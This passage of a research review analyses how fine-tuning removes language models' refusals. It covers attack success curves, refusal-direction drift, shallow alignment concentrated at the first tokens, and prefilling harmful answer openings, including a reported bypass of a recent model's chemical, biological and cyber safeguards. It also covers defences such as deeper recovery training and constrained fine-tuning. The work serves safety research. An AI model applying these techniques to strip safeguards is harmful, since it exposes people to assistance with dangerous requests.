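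If we interpolate linearly between the measured points and treat step 6 as the end, the attack success rate (ASR) completes 10% of its rise by step 0.8, 50% by step 2.8 and 90% by step 4.5. Going from 10% to 90% takes 3.7 steps, which is longer than the 2.8 steps needed to reach the midpoint, so the loss of safety training counts as graded.

This result doesn't depend much on the straight lines between tests. It is enough to assume that the ASR never fell between them. The ASR had completed 24% of its rise by step 2 and 87% by step 4, so going from 10% to 90% of the rise took at least two steps, and the midpoint came no later than step 4. The width is therefore at least half of x₅₀, well above the one-quarter threshold for a steep loss. No single step can account for more than 54.0 of the 86.4 points.

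These are only four points from one model, and each is an average over prompts, so the model may have switched from refusing to complying with individual requests in a single step. The log-odds of an average also differ from the average of the log-odds, so the table cannot show how the probability of refusing any particular request changed.

A graded loss can still be fast. Six batches of 64 contain at most 384 examples, counting repeats, and a company that first tested a customer's model after ten steps would find nearly all of its refusals gone.

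### The refusal signal inside the model

During those six steps, the model's token probabilities changed most at the start of the answer. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples and tracked the part of its activations associated with refusing.

At each layer, the activation for a token is a list of 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Earlier research had found that a few directions in this space control whether a model refuses. Asif and Amiri located such directions, b₁ to bₖ, in the original model and defined its refusal cone as every arrow that adds up non-negative amounts of them:

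C = { α₁b₁ + … + αₖbₖ, with every αⱼ ≥ 0 }

Their breakdown of the cone lists four directions. Most of their measures compare a harmful prompt's activation h with the whole linear space that these directions span. Alignment is the length of the part of h inside this refusal space divided by the full length of h, so a value of 1 means h lies entirely within it. Refusal strength (they call it projected magnitude) is the length of that part, here relative to its value before training.

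Drift measures how far the space itself has moved. Asif and Amiri located the refusal directions again in each fine-tuned checkpoint and compared the new space with the original one. Drift is 1 minus the average cosine of the angles between the two spaces, so it is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular.

| Checkpoint | ASR | Alignment | Refusal strength | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
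| 0 | 7% | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 11% | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 17% | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 23% | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| 700 | 31% | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 41% | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.31 |

All four quantities change steadily, with no plateau or abrupt change. From checkpoint 100 onwards, drift grows by 0.06 from each row to the next, while the ASR rises by 6, 6, 8 and 10 points. Each of those rises is between 0.4 and 0.5 in log-odds, so the ASR increases almost linearly with drift on that scale.

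Any two quantities that change steadily during training will appear related, so this alone is weak evidence that drift causes the loss. Asif and Amiri found stronger evidence by repeating the training with a penalty on changes inside the refusal space, at five strengths. One strength held the final drift to 0.15, and the ASR ended at 17%. The run without a penalty had the same ASR at checkpoint 200, when its drift was 0.13. The ASR therefore seems to depend more on how far the refusal space has moved than on how long training has lasted.

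However, the table probably doesn't describe ordinary fine-tuning, because its last row matches the results for representation fine-tuning, a method that leaves the model's weights alone and learns small edits to its activations. When Asif and Amiri trained the same model on ten harmful examples with LoRA, the ASR reached 69% to 75%, depending on the benchmark. They describe the damage as rapid under both methods, but the table's steady climb to 41% may understate how steeply the ASR rises under LoRA.

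The refusal space also moves unevenly. Its drift grew by 0.07 over the first 100 checkpoints and by only 0.06 over the last 300. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) likewise found that the refusal direction drifted sharply early in instruction fine-tuning. Neither result suggests that the internal signal stays stable for a while and then changes abruptly.

### A plateau under benign data

Benign data usually weakens refusals more slowly, so researchers can test the model many more times as they weaken. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat on 5,000 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca. They used LoRA with batches of eight for ten epochs, or about 6,250 gradient steps, and saved a checkpoint every 150 steps.

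They wanted to know whether benign training moves the weights in the same direction as harmful training. To find that direction, they trained a separate copy of each model on 3,000 unsafe examples and subtracted the original weights θ₀ from the result. This gave a danger direction V. They then measured how far the benign run had moved along it by step t:

p(t) = ⟨θₜ − θ₀, V⟩ / ‖V‖

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two sets of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. Wang and colleagues built two danger directions from two unsafe datasets. They built a safety direction by training a copy with DPO on safety data. To check the danger directions, they added larger and larger multiples of each to the original weights, and all three models became less safe.

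In all six combinations of model and dataset, the weights moved further along both danger directions throughout training and hardly moved along the safety direction. Safety fell in every case, but less evenly. Wang and colleagues measured safety with a reward model that gives safer answers higher scores. As Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, its weights first moved quickly along the danger directions, from 0 to 6.0, while its average score fell from about 5.0 to 4.0. The weights then moved more slowly, but the score fell further, to below 1.0.

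Runs of different sizes show the same pattern. After training on 3,000 Alpaca examples, Qwen3-8B had moved about 8 units along one danger direction and scored 3.8. After 50,000 examples, it had moved about 12 units and scored −0.3. If it started from the same score of about 5.0, its score fell by about 1.2 points over the first 8 units and about 4.1 points over the next 4.

Five of the six main runs had this pattern of a slow decline followed by a fast one. Llama-3.1 declined more evenly on Alpaca, although it had two phases on Dolly. A slow decline before the fast one is therefore common with benign data, but it depends on both the model and the dataset.

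Even in the fast phase, the model lost safety over many steps rather than in a single jump. Wang and colleagues ranked the 150-step intervals by how much safety the model lost per unit of distance its weights moved. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, with one of the danger directions, the top five intervals began at steps 3,750, 4,200, 5,250, 5,700 and 5,850, spread over about a third of the run. The weights were moving more slowly by then, which favours late intervals in this ranking and makes the collapse look sharper against distance moved than against steps.

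### What the plateau might mean

Wang and colleagues take the plateau as evidence that the model stays safe under moderate changes to its weights and becomes unsafe once it leaves a safe region. A simpler explanation is possible because they had the model always choose its most probable token. The probability of refusing could fall steadily while the written answers, and hence the score, stayed almost the same, as in the invented example of ten prompts that all started at 65%. Measuring the probability of a refusal at each checkpoint would help distinguish the two explanations.

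*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a third possible explanation for the plateau. Early updates for an unrelated task may barely move the weights along the directions on which safety depends, but gradient descent soon moves them along those directions too. This does not fit easily with the Qwen3-8B run, in which movement along the danger directions was fastest at the start. Both can be true only if the danger directions differ from the ones that matter most for safety.

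Wang and colleagues obtained the danger directions by supervised fine-tuning, which they also used in their benign runs, but they obtained the safety direction with DPO. Part of the movement "towards danger" could therefore be a change that supervised fine-tuning makes to the weights on any data.

Some results from *Safety Offset Learning* support this suspicion. It compared weight changes after 25 steps on 100 examples, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The change from one harmful dataset had a similarity of 0.29 to the change from ordinary Alpaca examples and 0.30 to the change from Alpaca examples reworded to provoke refusals. These similarities are nearly the same, even though the reworded data weakened safety considerably and the ordinary data barely affected it. With another harmful dataset, the similarities were 0.11 and 0.14.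 Movement along a danger direction is therefore a poor measure of lost safety by itself, even though adding enough of that direction to a model makes it unsafe.

### How training settings create or hide a jump

Wang and colleagues chose a low learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for these runs because it gives smoother trajectories. The smoothness of a curve therefore depends partly on the learning rate.

Suppose the log-odds of compliance start at −4 and rise by 0.5 with every gradient step. The ASR is then 1.8% at the start, 12% at step 4, 50% at step 8, 88% at step 12 and 98% at step 16. If the learning rate were eight times as high and the model followed the same path, the ASR would reach 50% after one step and 98% after two. At sixteen times the original rate, it would reach 98% after one step. No checkpoint could be saved partway through that step, so the loss would count as threshold-like even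 though the log-odds rise linearly along the path.

Tests spaced sixteen steps apart at the original learning rate would give the same two numbers, but the experimenter can then repeat the run and save more checkpoints. When one large step does all the damage, saving more checkpoints doesn't help, and the experimenter has to lower the learning rate or test weights interpolated between those from before and after the step.

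Real models don't follow exactly the same path at every learning rate, but the rate has a large effect on the outcome. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 Dolly examples that their method rated as especially risky. The ASR was 13.9% at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 71.3% at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Guan and colleagues found that harm from their outlier examples rose to a plateau at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵. An experimenter who tested only rates on the plateau would conclude that the learning rate doesn't matter. Testing only very low rates might lead them to conclude that the data were safe.

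Many training schedules also change the learning rate during the run. They often begin with a warm-up, in which the rate rises from near zero over the first steps. The weights hardly move during a warm-up, so a curve plotted against steps starts flat whether or not the model resists the fine-tuning. Lowering the rate towards the end of the run flattens the end of the curve in the same way. Plotting the loss of safety training against the distance the weights have moved removes both effects, but requires choosing which direction to measure.

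Batch size sets the number of steps in an epoch, so tests after one epoch can come at quite different points in training. With 100 examples, one epoch is ten steps at a batch size of ten, but only two at a batch size of 64, if the 36 left over form a smaller batch. Batch size can also affect the final result. When Guan and colleagues trained on 100 outlier examples, harm tended to peak at batch sizes between 10 and 20, possibly because larger batches leave fewer steps and smaller ones make each step noisier.

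Uneven spacing between checkpoints can also distort the shape of a curve. Asif and Amiri's checkpoints are 100 apart at first and 300 apart at the end. The ASR rises by 4, 6, 6, 8 and 10 points between successive rows of their table, which looks like acceleration. Per 100 checkpoints, however, it rises by 4, 6, 3, 2.7 and 3.3 points, so it climbed slightly more slowly in the second half of the run.

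Even a large number of checkpoints can be too far apart to show how quickly safety training is lost. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on harmful examples at three learning rates, with and without protective training beforehand, and tested each run at 21 checkpoints. Each run made three passes through 9,000 examples. If the checkpoints were evenly spaced, the model processed about 1,300 examples between tests, over three times as many as Llama-2 processed in its whole six-step run. The comparison is rough because the models and settings differ, but a loss as fast as Llama-2's would be over before the second test.

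In the long runs, protective training often delayed the rise in harm but didn't prevent it, so an experimenter who stopped early could mistake the delay for lasting resistance.

The choice of measure also affects these curves. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tested models after every epoch of training on Alpaca, using one judge for compliance and another for harm, and found that the compliance rate was generally higher than the harm rate.

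### Losses that partly reverse

In one set of runs, safety fell and then recovered while the training data stayed the same, a pattern that none of these descriptions allows for. *Safety Offset Learning* added alarming keywords to harmless Alpaca instructions, so that the model was inclined to refuse them, and trained Llama-3.2-3B to give the original helpful answers. When the keywords were at the end of every instruction, the model soon began to comply with harmful requests, but its safety had largely recovered by step 300. It recovered only partly when the keywords were scattered at random through the instructions.

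The likely reason is that the model learned a shortcut. If the keywords are always in the same place, it can learn to ignore that place without refusing less in general. It can't do this when the keywords are scattered. Results for Llama-3.1-8B fit this explanation. Before training, the model refused 94% of instructions with four keywords at the end and 91% of those with the same four scattered, so the two datasets conflicted with its existing behavior about equally. After 300 training steps, the ASR was 5% with the keywords at the end and 69% with them scattered, although each figure comes from a single run.

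If the smaller model had been tested only at step 300, keywords at the end of an instruction would have seemed to do almost no damage at any time. A single test near the early peak would instead have made a temporary loss of safety look permanent.

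## Measurements at each position in the answer

Qi and colleagues (2024) found that as Llama-2-7B-Chat lost its refusals over six gradient steps, its token probabilities changed far more at the start of its answers than later on. They think this is because safety training had itself mainly changed the first few tokens of the answer, which they call shallow safety alignment. If they are right, harmful fine-tuning only has to change a few tokens to remove a whole refusal. That would explain why so little training is enough, but not necessarily why the loss should be sudden.

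### How refusals begin

A safety-trained model tends to open its refusals with the same few words. On the 330 HEx-PHI requests, 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and 96.7% of the answers from Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT began with "I am unable". Gu, Wang and colleagues found that all of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals of 50 AdvBench requests began with the token "I" (*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, 2025).

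Qi and colleagues tested the effect of these openings alone. They gave harmful requests to base models, which have had no safety training, supplied the first words of a refusal and let the models continue. Supplying the first words of an answer is called prefilling.

| Opening words supplied | ASR, Llama-2-7B base | ASR, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
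| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The safety-trained versions of the two models had ASRs of 0% and 2.1% without an added opening. Starting a base model's answer with five words of refusal therefore made it about as safe as a safety-trained model. This is probably because people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" in pretraining text rarely go on to do what someone asked. Safety training could produce nearly all of its measured benefit by making such openings more likely, without otherwise changing the model.

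### Comparing two models token by token

To find out whether safety training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model with its base model at every position in an answer. They used the KL divergence, which measures how far one model's next-token probabilities differ from another's. At position k it is

Dₖ = Σᵥ p_safe(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) · ln [ p_safe(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ]

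Here x is the request, y₁…yₖ₋₁ are the tokens of the answer so far, and the sum runs over every token v that could come next. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every v.

Suppose the safety-trained model gives "I" a probability of 98% as the first token and the base model gives it 10%. If all other tokens count as a single alternative, the divergence is 0.98 · ln(0.98/0.10) + 0.02 · ln(0.02/0.90), or about 2.16. If the safety-trained model gives a later word a probability of 60% and the base model gives it 55%, the divergence there is only about 0.005.

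Qi and colleagues ran this test on harmful answers from a GPT-3.5 Turbo model that had lost its safety training. In both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Given the opening of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model therefore predicts much the same next words as the base model.

Some protection may remain at the later tokens even if the divergence at each one is low, because small differences can add up. If a safety-trained model has a 1% chance of breaking off at every token of a harmful answer, and the base model has a 0.01% chance, the divergence at each token is only 0.04. Yet over 100 tokens, the safety-trained model has a 63% chance of breaking off. Researchers have to test the model's behaviour to find out whether any protection remains there.

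### Starting the answer with harmful text

Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers with the first tokens of harmful ones. The attack success rate was near zero with no prefilled tokens, 42.1% with five, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty. About three-quarters of the rise came within the first five tokens, as one would expect if most of the protection is at the start of the answer.

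Some protection may survive later in the answer, though. Even after forty tokens of a harmful answer, 43% of the continuations did not receive the judge's top harm score. Some of these may have been poor or incomplete answers rather than refusals.

### Why training rarely goes deeper

Ordinary safety training gives a model few chances to learn to stop partway through a harmful answer. In the supervised stage, the model imitates answers written by people, who don't naturally write half a set of dangerous instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward applies to answers the model generates itself. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalises what it would write after one.

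Preference data may add to the problem. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, a separate group (Qi, Qiu and colleagues) found that the early tokens often contain what distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one.

Even training on complete refusals may teach little at later positions. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, start from the tendency of language models to continue whatever they have begun. A base model that has already read "I cannot fulfill your" can predict the rest of the refusal quite well, so the later tokens have little to teach it. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its next-token probabilities with respect to the weights is smaller than

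C · √(2ε)

where C is a limit on how strongly the weights affect the scores of the tokens. With ε = 0.02 the limit is 0.2C, and with ε = 0.0002 it is 0.02C. They show that the training signals of both supervised fine-tuning and DPO shrink at later positions for this reason.

Real models satisfy the assumption only loosely. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. At that value the limit equals C, so the theorem rules nothing out. Lyu and colleagues argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many different words could carry the same meaning. That is reasonable, but the result then only explains why a model learns less from later tokens, without proving that it learns almost nothing from them.

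Young (2026) reaches a stronger conclusion in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* by looking at harm instead of predictability. The paper proves that the training signal concentrates on the positions where the answer's harmfulness is decided and is zero after them. If the first three words determine whether an answer will be harmful, the fourth receives no signal, however hard it is to predict. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the concentration of signal on early positions to the structure of the training loss, in which early tokens affect all later predictions but a later token contributes only to its own. That explanation would apply to any text, harmful or not.

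Lyu and colleagues also argue that depth is only part of the problem. At every position in the answer, a model tends to continue what it has begun, so making refusals a little longer would not by itself teach it to abandon a harmful passage that starts later.

### What fine-tuning changes first

Harmful fine-tuning changes the model's predictions most at the same early tokens. For the 100 harmful examples in the six-step run, Qi and colleagues measured the loss, −log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), and the size of its gradient at each position t in the training answers. They also measured the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original one at each position in the fine-tuned model's own answers to HEx-PHI requests. All three were largest at the first few tokens.

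The loss is high at the start of the answer because a safety-trained model assigns a very low probability to a compliant opening. If it gives the first word of the training answer a probability of 0.1%, the loss on that word is 6.9, while a later word with a probability of 60% has a loss of 0.5. The gradients differ less. The size of the gradient on the correct token's score is one minus the token's probability, which is 0.999 for the first word and 0.4 for the later one.

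Benign data can have a similar effect. Safety-trained models learn to start helpful answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the responses in many datasets skip such phrases, so the first tokens again produce large gradients. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on dialogue summaries and on database queries, and in each case found that most of the damage to safety occurred within the first ten steps.

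| Benign training data | ASR before | After 10 steps | After more than 600 steps | Share of the rise in the first 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 1.5% | 13.6% | 14.9% | 90% |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 22.1% | 25.5% | 86% |

They suggest that the large early updates to how the model opens helpful answers also affect how it opens refusals. These curves differ sharply from the slow-then-fast decline that Wang and colleagues found with benign data. But the learning rate here was four times as high and the data differed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

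### Cheap or sudden?

A change to the opening can redirect the whole answer because a model writes each token in the light of the ones before it. The probability of a harmful answer h with n tokens is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(h₂…hₙ | x, h₁)

Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which safety training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The model never gives the harmful answer, but would complete it if made to write the first token. Fine-tuning then needs to restore only the first token's probability to bring back hundreds of tokens of harmful text.

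This makes the loss cheap, but it doesn't make it sudden. Let q be the probability that the answer opens with a refusal, r the ASR after such an opening, and c the ASR after a compliant one. Then

ASR = q · r + (1 − q) · c

If r and c stay fixed, the ASR rises linearly as q falls. The ASR could jump only if q did, and q varies continuously with the weights.

There is also no reason to expect q to collapse after a delay. If the model had only two possible openings, the push towards compliance would be one minus the probability of complying, so it would be almost constant at first and fade as compliance became likely. If each unit of push also moved the log-odds of complying by the same amount, they would rise at a nearly steady rate and then level off. The log-odds of the ASR roughly followed this pattern in the six-step run.

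The sampling method can still make individual requests flip quickly from refusal to compliance. Qi and colleagues used top-p sampling with a cutoff of 0.6, so the model chose only among the most probable tokens that together reach 60%. If it had two possible openings, one refusing and one complying, it would always refuse while refusal had a probability above about 60% and always comply once that fell below about 40%. Requests also share their refusal openings, so an update that makes "I cannot" less likely for one request probably does so for many, which would bring their flips closer together. Shallow safety training could steepen the average curve in this way, but it would not create a threshold in the underlying probabilities.

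Fine-tuning probably also changed what the model writes after it has started to comply. Llama-2-7B-Chat never answered harmfully when its answer began with a refusal, so r is about 0, and the prefilling test puts c at no more than about 57%. If fine-tuning had changed only the opening, the formula would limit the ASR to about 57%, but the ASR reached 87.9% after six steps. The comparison is rough, because the fine-tuned model may choose openings that lead to harm more reliably than the supplied ones did.

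Deeper safety training might make the loss look more sudden. In a hypothetical example, one model can refuse only at the first token, while another has a 5% chance of stopping to refuse at each of the first 100 tokens. Both start with an ASR of 0.6%, and fine-tuning then lowers every chance of refusing by the same fraction.

| Chance of refusing, relative to the start | ASR, one chance to refuse | ASR, 100 small chances |
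|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 20.5% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 40.4% | 4.8% |
| 40% | 60.2% | 13.3% |
| 20% | 80.1% | 36.6% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

The model with one chance becomes less safe at an even rate from the start, while the model with many chances seems almost unharmed until most of its protection has gone, and then fails quickly. If real models behaved like this, an early and fairly even rise in harm would be a sign of shallow safety training, and a long plateau followed by a collapse, of deeper training.

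### Two remedies as causal tests

The per-token measurements show only that changes at the early tokens accompany the loss of refusals. To test whether these changes cause the loss, Qi and colleagues varied the depth of the safety training and restrained the early tokens during fine-tuning.

For the first test, they took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce the refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful answer. The loss was

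0.2 · Σ −log p(r | x, h₁…hₖ) + 0.8 · Σ −log p(y′ | x′)

The second sum used the model's original answers y′ to ordinary requests x′. Half of the time k was zero, which made the example an ordinary refusal, and otherwise k was a random number from 1 to 100. This recovery training raised the KL divergence from the base model at later tokens, as intended. With 5 to 40 harmful tokens prefilled, the ASR fell from 42%–57% to 2.8%–4.5%. The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

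For the second test, they used the original model and changed the fine-tuning loss so that it resists large changes at chosen positions. Let R be the probability that the model now gives a training token divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The new loss multiplies the ordinary gradient at position t by

wₜ = 2 / (1 + R^βₜ)

At the start R is 1, so the weight wₜ is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the token becomes more probable, the weight shrinks, and it shrinks faster when βₜ is larger. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 after that. Once a token is ten times as probable as it was at the start, its weight is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four, and 0.89 at later positions. They combined this limit with a ten-step warm-up to keep the learning rate low while the limit was still weak.

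The table gives ASRs for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning. The persona examples extend the ten from the 2023 experiments to a hundred.

| Fine-tuning data | Standard | Warm-up only | Limit only | Limit and warm-up | Standard, after recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% | 55.2% |
| 100 persona examples | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% | 53.9% |
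| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Maths problems | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% |

Experiments with the limit are good evidence that most of the harm from the harmful examples requires change at the first tokens. When Qi and colleagues applied the weak setting of 0.1 at every position, including the first five, the ASR was 86.2%. Strengthening the limit on only those five tokens reduced it to 4.6%. Applying the strong setting of 2 everywhere reduced it further, to 0.5%, but interfered with learning ordinary tasks. After training on maths problems, the model's accuracy on them was 2.1%, compared with 25.5% before training and 41.7% after standard fine-tuning. The model also improved less at summarising dialogue than it did under standard fine-tuning, but learned database queries nearly as well.

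Without the warm-up, the ASR reached 29.1% despite the limit, probably because the limit has no effect on the first step and little effect until the probabilities have moved. Two ordinary steps had produced a similar ASR of 22.4% in the six-step run. Safety training is lost in only a few steps, so a limit that takes effect after one or two steps acts late.

With benign data, the warm-up accounted for most of the reduction in the ASR. On dialogue summaries, the warm-up alone cut the ASR from 23.4% to 3.8%, while the limit alone did not reduce it. This supports the idea that large early updates caused the damage. A sharp early rise in the ASR under benign fine-tuning can therefore come more from the training schedule than from the data. A warm-up made no such difference with the harmful examples, which kept pushing the model in the same direction once the learning rate had risen.

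Recovery training also reduced the harm, but much less when the fine-tuning data was openly harmful. After fine-tuning on such data, a model that had become very hard to mislead by prefilling still reached an ASR of 55.2%. Part of this improvement may come from the additional ordinary refusals in the recovery training rather than from its depth. Qi and colleagues measured these ASRs only at the end of training, so they don't show whether the deeper model's safety declined steadily or, as in the invented example, held at first and then failed.

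Kazdan and colleagues (2025) have since shown that some fine-tuning damage is not confined to the early tokens.

### Newer models and a later decision

Prefilling still defeats at least one recent model. In November 2026, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI published *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), which tested the model on requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers wrote the opening of its answer. Both results came from the same weights, so a near-perfect refusal rate on direct requests is little evidence of how well the model is protected after the opening of its answer, or of how much fine-tuning it could withstand.

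Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make use of shallowness in *ShallowDefend*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to begin each turn by assessing what the user wants, then to write an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and only then to reply. In one version, the reinforcement learning reward was based on whether the decision matched the conversation's known status as harmful or harmless. The method targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. Across five sets of such attacks, it raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% on Llama-3.1. The share of harmless requests that the model refused also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% on one test and from 30.0% to 54.4% on another.

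Ma and colleagues report that, when the trained and untrained models are given the same instructions, the KL divergence between them spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision instead of at the first token. However, they measured it along ordinary replies from the base model, which contain no assessment or decision, so the peak matches the decision only in the number of tokens from the start of the reply.

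Their experiments on the decision are more convincing. When they forced the untrained model to write "refuse", all its replies were safe, much as starting with a refusal had made base models safe. Forcing it to write "comply" made it far less safe. The trained models stayed much safer than the untrained ones even after a forced "comply", so the training had affected the reply as well as the decision.

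Ma and colleagues tested whether protection lasts after the decision by forcing a decision to refuse and then prefilling the start of a harmful reply. A handful of harmful tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model still lost its safety gradually as the number of tokens grew, and the trained Qwen model ended up little better than its untrained version. None of these tests involved harmful fine-tuning. A short decision label might be just as easy to change as a refusal opening, since a few examples in which the model decides to comply could shift it.

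### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so their first tokens are not part of the answer, but these tokens still matter. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models from DeepSeek with ordinary chat models from the same pretrained families. They measured how strongly each model's activations pointed along directions associated with refusal. This signal was partly similar in the two groups while the models read a harmful request, but at the first generated token it dropped sharply in the reasoning models and stayed strong in the chat models.

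Most of the reasoning models' responses opened with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they eventually refused. When Yang and colleagues replaced this opening with a single word about safety, the attack success rate fell from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model. Longer openings, of up to eight tokens, did not work consistently better. These results suggest that the start of the reasoning can influence what follows even when it contains no refusal.

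The drop in the refusal signal is a less reliable indicator of safety. Relative to the signal's strength, the gap between the reasoning model and its chat counterpart widened by 189% in the 8-billion-parameter pair and by only 20% in the 7-billion-parameter pair, yet the 7-billion model was less safe.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) examined how early the outcome is settled. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal state at the first reasoning token, whether it would ultimately refuse. In four families of open-weight models, the classifier ranked a random refusal above a random compliant answer 84% to 95% of the time. The first token itself predicted refusal far less well. This is compatible with the results of Yang and colleagues, because a word that opens nearly every response can't distinguish refusals from compliance,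 even if replacing it can change the outcome.

Later reasoning seldom changed whether a model leaned toward refusing or complying. Ri and colleagues cut the reasoning off after its first 20% and sampled several final answers from that point. They scored disagreement among the answers from 0 (all agree) to 1 (an even split between refusing and complying). The average was below 0.2, and a score of 0.2 corresponds to a split of about 95 to 5. For 70% to 97% of requests, the usual outcome was the same whether the models reasoned first or answered at once.

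Some developers try to give the reasoning a larger role. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) trains models to restate the problem, assess whether the request is harmful, and solve the problem only if the request is harmless. Without the restatement step, the models became noticeably worse at reasoning.

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Ri and colleagues followed a model through harmful fine-tuning, so no one has measured how safety training is lost at each position in a reasoning model's output. The probability of a refusal phrase at the first token would not be enough to measure this, because it is close to zero in these models even when they go on to refuse. For each checkpoint, an experimenter could instead stop the reasoning at several points and sample final answers from there. That would show whether fine-tuning first changes the model's initial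 leaning or its ability to reverse it later.

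## Measurements of how far the weights can move before safety fails

Instead of fine-tuning a model, researchers can move its weights a chosen distance themselves and test whether it still refuses. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, did this with Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B. They drew a random direction d and measured

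f(α) = S(θ + α·d)

where θ stands for the original weights, α sets how far to move, and S is the attack success rate (ASR). They scaled d so that its size in each layer equalled the size of that layer's weights. At α = 0.1, every layer has therefore moved by a tenth of its own size.

In all four models, the attack success rate stayed close to its starting value while α was small, then rose so steeply that Peng and colleagues compare it to a step function. They call the safe region around the original weights the safety basin. By contrast, Llama-2's scores on three MMLU subjects changed gradually along the same kind of path.

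Some of Llama-2's answers illustrate the curves. At α = −0.25, the model still wrote fluently and solved a simple sum, but it began to comply with a request for a tutorial on computer viruses. At α = 0.25, the same distance in the opposite direction, it refused that request but failed to understand the sum. At −0.5 and 0.5, it produced nonsense. Even along a single line, a model can lose its refusals before or after its other abilities, depending on which way the weights move.

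### How steep is the edge?

The curves come from only 80 AdvBench prompts, scored by searching the responses for refusal phrases. With 80 prompts, a true ASR of 2% would produce no successes about one time in five, so the flat floor of the basin could hide a small rise. The phrase search also counts nonsense as a successful attack. But the prompts and the phrase search don't account for the basin, because it appeared again when Peng and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 as the judge and when they tried a second set of prompts, and Llama-2 stayed fluent up to an α of about 0.4.

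The spacing of the tests is a bigger problem. Each axis is divided into 20 steps, so neighbouring points are about 0.05 apart if α runs from −0.5 to 0.5. A rise spread over a whole interval would look vertical on the graph, even though it would correspond to moving every layer by 5% of its size.

Peng and colleagues also had the models always choose the most probable token, so a steady fall in the probability of refusing could look like a flat basin with a steep edge. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found results that fit this explanation in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. When they marked each answer as a success or a failure, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and a Mistral model had basins for maths, coding and general knowledge as well as safety. When they scored Qwen2.5-7B on a benchmark based on the probabilities it gave to text, the curve was smooth, with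 no basin. They think Peng and colleagues saw a gradual decline in capability because that study measured capability with probabilities. If so, the contrast between safety and capability comes mostly from how each was scored.

Chen and colleagues argue that thresholds are only part of the explanation. When they added random noise to Qwen2.5-7B's weights, the model kept refusing but worded its refusals differently, so the noise was large enough to change which tokens were most probable. However, all the refusals they print begin with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with", and a response's opening largely determines whether the model refuses. In these examples, the noise changed only the words after this opening, so they are compatible with a simple threshold at the first few tokens.

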